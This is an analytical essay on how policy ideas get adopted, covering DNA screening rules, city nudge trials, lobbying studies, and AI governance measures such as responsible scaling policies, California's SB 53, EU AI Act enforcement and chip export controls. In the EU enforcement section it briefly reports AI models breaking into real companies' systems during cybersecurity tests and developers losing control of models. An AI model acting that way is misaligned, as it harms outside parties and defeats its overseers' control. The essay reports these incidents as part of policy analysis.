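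On November 5, 2026, fifteen months late, the White House issued the new policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and report suspicious orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

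As of late 2026, screening is mandatory for American scientists with federal grants and for the suppliers that want their business. No federal law requires it of anyone else. A later president can change the executive policy, and NIST's part depends on money that Congress may not provide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier, but neither has passed.

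*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a digest by 王 (2026), reports that Endy told *Science* the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to limits on the government's jurisdiction and gridlock in Congress as reasons for the long delay. The jurisdiction argument fits the record well. A president can attach conditions to grants without new legislation, and neither the 2024 framework nor the 2026 policy went further. The advocacy group ARI, in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), asked Congress for clearer authority to regulate synthesis for this reason. Industry opposition, which explains a good deal about CFCs and the climate bill, does not explain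 this delay well. Many of the large companies already screen, and major American ones have endorsed a law for the whole market. Their motive resembles that of the American CFC producers who wanted rules for their European rivals, since a firm that screens bears a cost that a careless competitor avoids.

Gridlock explains less about the years before 2024, when Congress was under little pressure to act. The danger was hypothetical, and the companies that might have demanded a law were managing with a voluntary standard. That changed only with worries about AI. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) covers a June 2026 letter in favor of mandatory screening, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* names the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the letter's signatories. ChinaTalk also notes that about a third of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, where an American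 law would reach only those that wanted American customers.

### Beside the successes

The three cases had most of what the success stories had. Oppenheimer's group was highly distinguished, its plan was far more detailed than Iklé's 1958 memorandum on warhead locks, and Hiroshima had focused attention sharply on the problem. Money does not explain the difference in outcomes, since Project 88 ran on a small budget while foundations and donors put hundreds of millions into preparing for the climate bill. Policy design does not explain it either, since the climate bill used the same method as the acid rain law, including the free permits.

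A better explanation may be how many people could refuse, and why they might. This would also explain where each idea stopped. Kennedy could order the locks himself, the vaccine donors were volunteers, and the Nunn–Lugar law drew on money the Pentagon already had. By contrast, the atomic plan needed the consent of the government with the most to lose from it, and 41 senators could stop the climate bill. Presidents took DNA screening as far as they could alone.

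The pattern has exceptions, though. Coal-state legislators blocked acid rain bills for years before the sulfur program passed easily. Almost every government could have refused the net zero goal in Paris, and none did, partly because the text required so little of each. It is also easy to identify who had the power to refuse after they have used it. Testing the pattern would require listing those people in advance. The climate campaigners tried to do this, but they wrongly counted John McCain as a likely supporter.

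Whether an idea counts as stalled depends on the date. A list of stalled ideas made in 1986 would have included tradable permits, which became law four years later. DNA screening belonged on such a list in the summer of 2025, but only half of it does now.

These are also famous failures. Each idea got far enough to leave researchers a record to study, such as a UN vote, a 140-page postmortem or a string of executive orders. Most ideas that fail do so much earlier, and nobody writes their history. All three cases are largely American.

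Nine cases, six successes and three failures, can settle little about why ideas succeed or fail. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with success and has a 50% chance of appearing in each case. The chance that it separates the successes from the failures with at most one exception is about 4%. We should therefore expect about one in 25 such features to do so by luck, and historians of these episodes have proposed at least 25 features.

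## How often officials take up research: counts and experiments

A few research teams have measured how often proposals succeed by first drawing up a complete list or a random sample of them, then checking what became of each one. Most of these proposals are much more modest than an international authority for uranium, and many are letters asking people to pay a bill.

### What thirty cities did with their own results

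In 2015 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral science to public services, opened an office in North America. Over the next few years it helped American cities test changes to the letters, emails and postcards they send to residents. In a typical trial, a city randomly chose some people with unpaid traffic fines to get a simpler notice, while others got the usual one. It compared how many in each group had paid within three months. Small changes like this, which steer people without altering any rule or price, are called nudges. In the average trial, 15% of the people who got no nudge did what the city wanted, and the nudge raised that share by 1.9 percentage points.

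*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined what 30 cities did after 73 trials of nudges. Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year contacting every department involved, and they got an answer for every trial. The city had used the nudge again after 20 of the trials, or 27%.

Conditions were very favorable for adopting the changes. City staff had helped design each one, lawyers and communications teams had approved it in advance, and the evidence came from the city's own residents.

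Before publishing, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers but also nudge specialists and government workers, to predict the results. The group's prediction of the overall adoption rate was close, but its predictions of what would make a city adopt a nudge were much less accurate.

| | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate, all trials | 32% | 27% |
| Adoption rate, third of trials with the smallest effects | 13% | 17% |
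| Adoption rate, third of trials with the largest effects | 49% | 38% |
| Extra adoption if the city already sent the letter or email before the trial | 11 points | 55 points |

Cities adopted 30% of the nudges with a positive and statistically significant effect, 25% of those with a positive effect that was not statistically significant, and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one. Larger cities adopted 32% of nudges, compared with 22% for smaller ones. Cities where someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department adopted 33%, compared with 19% for other cities. Neither difference was statistically significant.

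The only factor that predicted adoption well was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. In 21 trials it had, and the trial changed the wording. Cities kept the new wording after 14 of these. In the other 52 trials the communication was new, and cities sent it again after only 6. Two of the nudges that cities dropped had raised the behavior they targeted by more than 20 percentage points.

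The paper's percentages can be converted back into numbers of trials, which makes it easier to see where the evidence counted.

| | Significant positive effect | No significant positive effect | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| City already sent the communication | 9 adopted of 10 | 5 of 11 | 14 of 21 |
| Communication was new | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 | 6 of 52 |
| All | 10 of 33 | 10 of 40 | 20 of 73 |

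Strength of evidence made almost no difference across the whole sample, as the common summary says, but it probably did matter in the top row, where a letter was going out anyway. Somebody had to choose the wording, and they mostly chose the version that worked. That row has only 21 trials, and a split that uneven would turn up by chance about one time in sixteen. Still, this explanation fits the bottom row, where cities ignored 22 of 23 proven successes because nobody had the job of sending the letter again.

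DellaVigna and colleagues call this organizational inertia, and they checked other explanations. Postage doesn't explain the gap, because it was just as wide for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, because the gap was the same between trials within a single city. The researchers also surveyed staff from cities that had passed up a successful nudge, along with 45 officials elsewhere, about what would have helped most. Both groups ranked priority from senior decision-makers as most useful, and stronger evidence and reminders as least useful. One respondent wrote that if a manager doesn't expect evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list."

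If the cities had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, and the effects had lasted, the targeted behavior would have improved by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The actual improvement was about 0.89 percentage points.

This count missed some influence. After 22% of the trials, officials mentioned that they had used a similar nudge for another purpose or had started running their own trials, and they mentioned this more often when the original result was significant. The evidence comes from officials' own reports, but it fits the kind of indirect use that Weiss described among mental health officials in the 1970s.

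### Rates in other settings

Few researchers have counted adoption at all. DellaVigna and colleagues found only a handful of comparable studies, some of them about companies.

| What was on offer | Who could adopt it | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 633 policies that China tried out in some regions first | National ministries and commissions | 54% went nationwide |
| 38 standard management practices, introduced by consultants | Textile plants in India | 46% nine years later |
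| 73 tested nudges | American city departments | 27% |
| 41 development projects with grants from USAID, the American aid agency | The organizations that ran them | 24% reached over a million people |
| A more efficient way to make soccer balls | 132 manufacturers in Pakistan | 14% |
| Car rental prices that vary with the age of the car | 10 sites of an American rental firm | None |

The rows measure different things, so their order means little. China's high rate partly reflects which places officials chose for the trials and how hard local politicians worked to make them succeed. The companies are still a useful comparison because they stood to profit from what they had learned, yet as a group they did no better than the governments.

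The USAID projects also support the point about existing routines. Projects that distributed their product through an established network were three times as likely to reach wide use as those that had to build one, although using an existing network may also have been cheaper.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

For policies that people fight over, the best count comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They wanted a random sample of everything that interest groups in Washington work on, including issues that die unnoticed, but no full list exists. So they picked organizations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the more active ones a higher chance, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently.

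This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002. They ranged from front-page news, such as permanent normal trade relations with China, to how much clinical social workers should be paid for treating patients in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years.

Policy had not changed at all on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four years. When policy did change, large changes outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one. Lobbying went on for at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues.

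Money made less difference than most people would expect. The side that wanted change had far more resources than its opponents on 12 issues and got some change on 5. The side defending existing policy had a similar advantage on 7 issues and prevented change on 6. On most issues the two sides had fairly similar resources, partly because a wealthy campaign for change tends to attract wealthy opponents. The president's position mattered more than money. With other factors held at typical values, advocates had a 24% chance of winning some change within two years if the administration was not defending the existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was.

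This is probably the closest anyone has come to the missing list of failures, and it is discouraging for reformers. It does not measure the use of research, though, since lobbyists want many things that no study recommends. Evidence plainly helped on at least one of the issues. A report found that removing sulfur from gasoline would cut harmful emissions significantly more than redesigning car engines would. Environmentalists and car manufacturers backed the idea, the oil refineries had trouble arguing against the science, and the Environmental Protection Agency's rule survived a change of president. It is hard to know how far the evidence would have got without a powerful industry's support.

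### Where the "17 years" comes from

Health researchers commonly say that a finding takes 17 years to reach patients, usually citing a 2000 paper by Balas and Boren. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, looked at 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited the Balas and Boren paper. Of these, 77 repeated the 17-year figure, and another 28 cited the paper for the general point that the process takes too long.

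Balas and Boren reached 17 years by adding the results of separate studies, each covering a different stage. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) pointed out in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* that one of those studies had found a range of 6 to 13 years. Using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

In a second, less often cited calculation in the same paper, Balas and Boren measured how quickly doctors in nine areas of medicine took up a treatment after a landmark study. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it takes 15.6 years to reach half of the possible cases (50 ÷ 3.2). About 6.3 of those years went by before the finding appeared in reviews and textbooks, and 9.3 more before half of practice had changed. The total depends on the choice of 50% as the target, and a target of 25% would have halved it.

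Two other estimates of 17 years timed different things, so they don't confirm the first. One traced advances in newborn care back through four generations of research papers and found an average of 17 years, ranging from 13 for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, to 21 for intravenous feeding. The other measured the time from discovering a drug to selling it, which averaged 12 years and ranged up to 17. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that few were comparable. Only one of the 23 followed a finding all the way into practice.

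A newer estimate is more reliable because it uses the same start and end points each time. *So what?*, an article on the impact of implementation science, reports that Khan and colleagues followed five measures against cancer from publication to implementation. The delay averaged 15 years, ranging from 13 for advising patients to quit smoking to 21 for mammograms.

The length of the delay affects the estimated return on research. One calculation put the yearly return on British heart research, counting only health gains, at 9% if the delay is 17 years, 13% if it is 10 years and 6% if it is 25.

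Delay can be measured only for findings that somebody eventually used, so the average leaves out everything that never reached a patient. It therefore doesn't measure how often research is adopted, though people tend to read it that way. A field could have a short average delay simply because its slower ideas were never adopted.

Faster adoption is also not always better. Morris and colleagues cite lidocaine, which doctors widely gave heart attack patients as a precaution for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Drugs that dissolve blood clots, which do work, became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them. The doctors who prescribed lidocaine, like the school districts that kept paying for DARE, were quite willing to adopt things.

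### Which party cites science

Researchers can now use databases to count how often policy documents cite scientific papers. Alexander Furnas, Dashun Wang and their colleagues did this for the United States in a study published in *Science* in April 2025. According to The Journalist's Resource, the study covered 49,345 reports and hearings from congressional committees, 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks, and 424,199 references to scientific work.

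Citations of science rose steadily over 25 years, but Democrats cited it more than Republicans throughout. Documents from committees that Democrats controlled were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science, according to the passage quoted in IFLScience's *Dramatic differences exist in how Republicans and Democrats use science when policymaking*. That estimate allows for the year and the committee, so it reflects how the same committee changes when the other party takes control, not only which subjects each party cares about. The gap was much wider among think tanks, where those on the Democratic side cited science about five times as often (KRCU Public Radio, 2025). Democrats were also more likely to cite high-impact papers, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025).

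The parties also cite mostly different papers. Furnas and Wang (2026) measured the overlap in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*. Both parties cited only 6.7% of the nearly 200,000 papers that either cited, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science*. It is therefore unusual for an advocate to give both parties the same study. When Roger Porter promoted emissions trading to Democrats as the work of Project 88, he was relying on a report that belonged to neither party.

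Citation counts can misstate how much research influences decisions, because committee staff can add footnotes to a conclusion that the chair reached months earlier, and a senator can absorb an argument without citing it. If Republican staff use research about as much as Democratic staff but cite it less, the counts can't detect that. The fivefold gap among think tanks is harder to explain this way, since publishing arguments is their main business.

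*How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* found only a weak correlation between how often policy documents cite a climate paper and how often other scientists cite it.

### Selling findings to mayors

None of these counts shows whether officials rejected a finding or never heard of it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied this question through two experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body whose conferences thousands of local politicians attend. Brazilian mayors suit this kind of study because each has real power over schools, health and local taxes, and there are more than 5,000 of them.

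The first experiment tested whether officials want research and whether it changes their minds. At conferences, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of the officials mayors, completed it alone on a tablet during breaks. Each official first guessed how much an early childhood development program would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The tablet then offered the result of a real study, describing the study only by its location and the number of children who took part.

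Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and stated the most they would give up to see the result. The tablet then picked a number at random. Officials who had offered at least that many tickets saw the result and gave up the number picked, not the number they had offered, so nobody could gain by offering more or less than the result was worth to them. The number picked was usually zero, so 80% to 90% of officials saw the result whatever they had offered. This let the researchers measure learning among officials with little interest in the result as well as those who were keen to see it. The average offer was worth about $36.

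When officials guessed again after seeing a study's result, they moved on average about 32% of the way from their first guess to the study's finding. An official who expected a gain of 0.5 and read about a gain of 0.2 would typically end up at 0.4. About a quarter gave the same answer again, though the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, which would have hidden small shifts.

Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, as they should, but not by nearly enough. In the standard theory of rational learning, the weight on a study relative to the weight on one's earlier belief should grow in proportion to the sample:

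(weight on study A ÷ weight on prior belief) ÷ (weight on study B ÷ weight on prior belief) = sample of A ÷ sample of B

The study in Colombia had 1,420 children and the one in Jamaica had 130, so officials should have given the Colombian study 10.9 times as much weight. They gave it 1.8 times as much. The two American studies had 4,667 and 123 children, so officials should have given the larger one 37.9 times as much weight, but they gave it 5.4 times as much. Hjort and colleagues cannot say whether officials trusted the small studies too much or the large ones too little. Officials also gave about equal weight to evidence from the United States and from developing countries, although a program in Jamaica might have seemed more relevant to them.

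Participants were paid with lottery tickets in an exercise run by researchers, so they may have behaved more studiously than they would at work. The second experiment was partly a response to this concern.

### Forty-five minutes in Brasília

In October and November 2016, Hjort and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,818 newly elected and re-elected mayors who had gathered in Brasília before taking office. They randomly invited 881 to a session on raising local tax revenue and used the other 937 as a comparison group. An experienced Brazilian instructor spoke for 30 minutes about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, then took questions for 15 minutes. The instructor presented trials from several countries, including one in Peru where a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10% and a letter adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. Attendees left with a short brief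 and an example of what a letter should contain.

Interviewers who did not know which mayors had received an invitation telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. They reached someone in 81% of them, often the official in charge of taxes. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the share sending reminders by 10 percentage points.

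The 10-point effect applies only to mayors who attended, and 37.9% of those invited did. Across everyone invited, the effect was therefore about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3), a rise from roughly 32% to 36%. The estimate for mayors who attended is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from about zero to about 20 points.

Several details make a real effect more likely. Tax officials, who had not been in the room and had less reason to flatter the organizers, reported the same increase as the mayors. Their beliefs about how well reminders work had also moved closer to the research, so the information had spread inside town halls. Mayors who could not run again responded about as much as those who could, although the sample was too small to detect modest differences. The session did not change the use of online purchasing, which it had not mentioned.

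It is less clear that the evidence itself caused the effect. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, or been prompted to think about taxes. Hjort and colleagues admit that a plain recommendation from the same people, with no studies behind it, might have worked as well. Testing this would require a third group of mayors who heard the advice without the research.

DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data to see whether their finding held there. They estimate that the session persuaded about 42% of attending mayors to adopt the recommended wording if their municipality already sent a letter, and about 3% if it didn't. The first figure is very uncertain, and another model fits the data equally well without it. But the difference is in the same direction as in the American cities.

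### Aid officials and Congress

Vivalt and Coville ran a similar test of beliefs about cash transfers and school meals on roughly 400 people at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. By Hjort and colleagues' account, these participants also paid too little attention to how precise a study was. Unlike the Brazilians, they responded more to good news about a program than to bad news, so a stream of mixed studies would leave them too optimistic.

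Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias and did not find it. The two groups may differ, since an aid official whose career depends on running programs has more reason to welcome good news than a mayor with a tight budget. The Brazilian estimate for large studies is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias.

The American Congress is harder to experiment on, but in 2021 Max Crowley and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned some congressional offices to a program connecting them with researchers on child and family policy. Offices in the program later valued research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. This gives some support to the idea that contact with researchers, like Ashton Carter's with senators in 1991, can change what legislators do. But introducing a bill is an early and easy step, and most bills go no further.

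### Cheap, reversible and unopposed

The experiments with clear results on adoption tested policies that were cheap to run, easy to abandon and free of organized opponents. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they cost little, were simple to send and were unlikely to cause political trouble. A mayor who dislikes the results can stop the letters the next year. The letters also bring in money, which Brazilian mayors badly wanted at the time. In the American cities, the team proposed only changes that the department could plausibly adopt, and the team cleared the legal and political obstacles before the trial began.

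On most of the 98 issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied, by contrast, somebody was working to keep things as they were. The experiments don't show that a good briefing would get a policy past such an opponent. If the letters had cost a powerful local company money, the company could have sent its own speaker to the conference.

Even a well-funded experiment needs many decision-makers who can each adopt the policy separately, so that researchers can randomly assign them to groups. Brazil has thousands of mayors, but only one president could order locks on nuclear warheads, and only one Congress could cap sulfur dioxide emissions. Researchers can randomly choose which offices get a briefing, as Crowley's team did, but not whether the country passes a law.

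Adoption is probably even rarer for large and contested policies, but this is not certain. The cities dropped successful nudges mostly because no senior person cared about them, and a policy in the headlines does not have that problem. Baumgartner and colleagues found slightly more large changes than failures among the few issues that got the most attention. But there were too few of those issues to generalize from, and three of the four that changed were major initiatives of the president. Across all 98 issues, the amount of attention an issue received was almost unrelated to whether policy changed.

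## How far AI policy ideas have travelled

At least two AI governance ideas have now gone all the way from a thinker's worry to a policy in force. In 2022, a reader commenting on *The longtermist AI governance landscape* doubted that any had. In 2023 a nonprofit proposed that AI developers write down when they would stop building stronger models, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish and follow safety policies. In 2020 think-tank researchers proposed denying China the machines that make advanced chips, and in 2022 the American government restricted China's access to both the machines and the chips. Two AI companies have adopted a third idea, bringing in independent evaluators to work inside the company, but no law requires it.

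The fact that a proposal came before a similar policy is weak evidence of influence, because officials who never read the proposal can arrive at the same idea. The evidence is stronger if an official names the source of a provision, or if the proposal's author later works in the office that adopts it.

### Safety policies for AI developers

Written safety policies began with *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR asked each developer to state what level of AI ability it could handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would stop training or releasing stronger models until those safeguards improved. METR credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

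METR thought that if tests showed a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to be confident that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help. The developer would also have to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it could not prevent misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it should develop no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

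METR wanted the idea to appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought those fears premature, so development would pause if tests found a dangerous ability, but not before. METR also anticipated a serious weakness in the idea. Careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so METR let a developer continue in some circumstances if its rivals were dangerous enough, provided the developer admitted to the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

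METR had designed these policies for companies rather than policymakers, and it expected voluntary promises to be inadequate. But it hoped the policies would be practice for regulation. Companies would work out the details, outsiders would criticize the results, and governments could later borrow the methods and hire people who had used them.

AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* reports that Anthropic published the first such policy in the same month, with four safety levels. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, each with its own name for the document. Supporters also campaigned for the idea. An October 2023 forum post, *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that people calling for a pause in AI development had no coherent proposal, while these policies were concrete and could "live or die" depending on public support. Others worried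 that companies would offer their policies as a substitute for regulation, and METR edited its page that month to reject that idea.

The idea reached governments early. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties, and pointed to discussions of responsible scaling in a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. They promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. METR probably influenced this promise, because it is close to METR's proposal and Donelan had already discussed the idea in public.

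### How California wrote it into law

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, got a stronger AI safety bill through the legislature in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative. In July 2025 Wiener added provisions on the largest companies' safety policies to a narrower bill, SB 53. He credited the expert group's recommendations in the press release announcing the change, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Because he named his source at the time, this is the best-documented step between the proposal and the law. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, two years and three days after METR published its page.

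Most of METR's five elements have a counterpart in the law, which applies in full to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| METR's element (2023) | Counterpart in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Limits: test results that would make it unsafe to continue | The company describes the thresholds it uses to judge catastrophic risk |
| Protections: the safeguards a given ability requires | The company describes its safeguards, including how it secures unreleased models |
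| Evaluation: tests that catch early warning signs | The company describes its assessments, and sends the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months |
| Response: readiness to pause | None; the law does not require a pause |
| Accountability: outsiders can check that the company keeps its commitments | The company publishes its framework, reviews it every year, reports serious incidents and protects whistleblowers |

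The missing pause matters most, because it was the reason METR's idea appealed to people who feared AI. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost other provisions, including some on liability, after lobbying by the technology industry.

Unlike a voluntary policy, the law carries a penalty. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state does not decide what counts as safe, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a version of its policy that no longer committed it to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

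METR's direct influence on the law is less certain than the expert group's. METR had mentioned a California senator's press release in 2023, which shows contact but not that METR wrote the law. METR probably had more influence through the companies. By 2025 the leading developers already had written policies, so Wiener could ask them to publish and follow these. METR had hoped for roughly this outcome, though nobody has shown that the state would have done nothing without METR.

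New York's RAISE Act shows how the order of events can mislead. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that the California law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. But New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, a month before Wiener's amendments to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers had agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. California influenced the final version of the RAISE Act but not the original idea. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three state laws now combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

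### Enforcing the safety policies

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the office does not appear to have brought a case yet. New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

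Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53's basic design as settled and concentrate on how California should implement it. Officials still have to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort through incident reports. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has since joined the emergency services office, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the governor's expert group, went to Anthropic and Dean Ball went to OpenAI. Ashton Carter and William Perry also joined the department that was carrying out their idea, but some of the people who know most about SB 53 now work for companies it regulates.

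The European Union arrived at similar rules through a different process. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply, and the EU published it on July 10, 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under the code's safety chapter, companies write a framework much like those METR proposed. The code came out the day after Wiener's press release, so the similarities between the two texts are more likely to come from what companies were already publishing than from one copying the other.

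The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, so a European fine could be far larger than a Californian one.

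The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, is probably more reliable on this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about twenty were asked about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request is a preliminary step and does not imply that a company has broken the rules.

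Staffing is a serious constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole AI Office has about 125, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express). The same article reports that American export control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model for months. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

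The scope of the EU's AI Act is also disputed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google said one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not apply to research and testing. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onward if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the incidents as the law's first real test. This is less of a problem in California, where SB 53 explicitly covers the risks of a company's internal use of its models.

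Safety policies have reached the implementation stage in California and the EU. Regulators there are collecting documents, but no company is known to have paid a fine for breaking its own safety policy.

### From chip research to the October 2022 rule

In April 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. China planned to make its own advanced chips, but chip factories depend on specialized machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan and Flynn argued that if those three countries withheld the machines, China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future and would have to keep importing chips.

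CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published the following January, recommended that American policy aim for the same dependence. It argued that if democracies controlled the production of advanced chips, they could ensure that others developed and used technologies such as AI safely and ethically.

People who had worked on the idea then went into government. Khan joined the National Security Council staff in April 2021. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became a senior White House adviser on technology and national security the same year. In the spring of 2022, Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, another White House official, had breakfast with Alan Estevez, who had just taken charge of export controls at the Commerce Department. They told him they were planning something big and would need help, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*.

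On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls it the most expansive export control action in decades. The United States had previously tried to keep China a couple of generations behind, but now sought to keep its lead as large as possible. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the rule and its successors first blocked sales of the advanced chips that developers use for frontier AI, then the software and machines for making those chips, and then the components China would need to build the machines itself.

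The movement of people is good evidence that CSET's research informed the rule, but weaker evidence that the rule depended on it. The Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China before Khan and Flynn published. The rule also went further than their main proposal, since they wanted China to keep buying foreign chips, but the government cut off the best ones. The two steps are complementary, though, because dependence on imports makes such a cutoff more effective.

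Former officials said Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill were central to getting the rule through. Estevez remembered the White House pushing to restrict more items while the Commerce Department, which is responsible for economic growth, wanted to restrict fewer. CSET has claimed influence on a different policy, the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. It quotes its director, Dewey Murdick, as saying that "a few policy analysts at CSET" contributed to the change of perspective behind the act. Murdick also said that experts had found the supply chain's weaknesses decades earlier, but nothing happened until people connected them to national and economic security.

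When the commenter expressed doubt in January 2022, this idea was nine months from adoption, and several of its supporters were already in the White House. It may not count as AI governance in the sense the commenter meant, because the main motive was competition with China rather than AI safety. But it began as research, became a plan and then a rule, and officials have been carrying it out since.

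Chip export controls moved quickly partly because, unlike universal DNA screening, they did not need Congress to act. An existing export control law let the Commerce Department restrict chips by regulation.

### Four years of changes to the chip rules

In October 2023 BIS tightened the rule, partly because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed versions for China that fell just under the limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put most of the world into tiers with different access to chips. That May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it had no replacement ready.

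Policy on chip sales to China also went back and forth. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and a few months later it let sales resume. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

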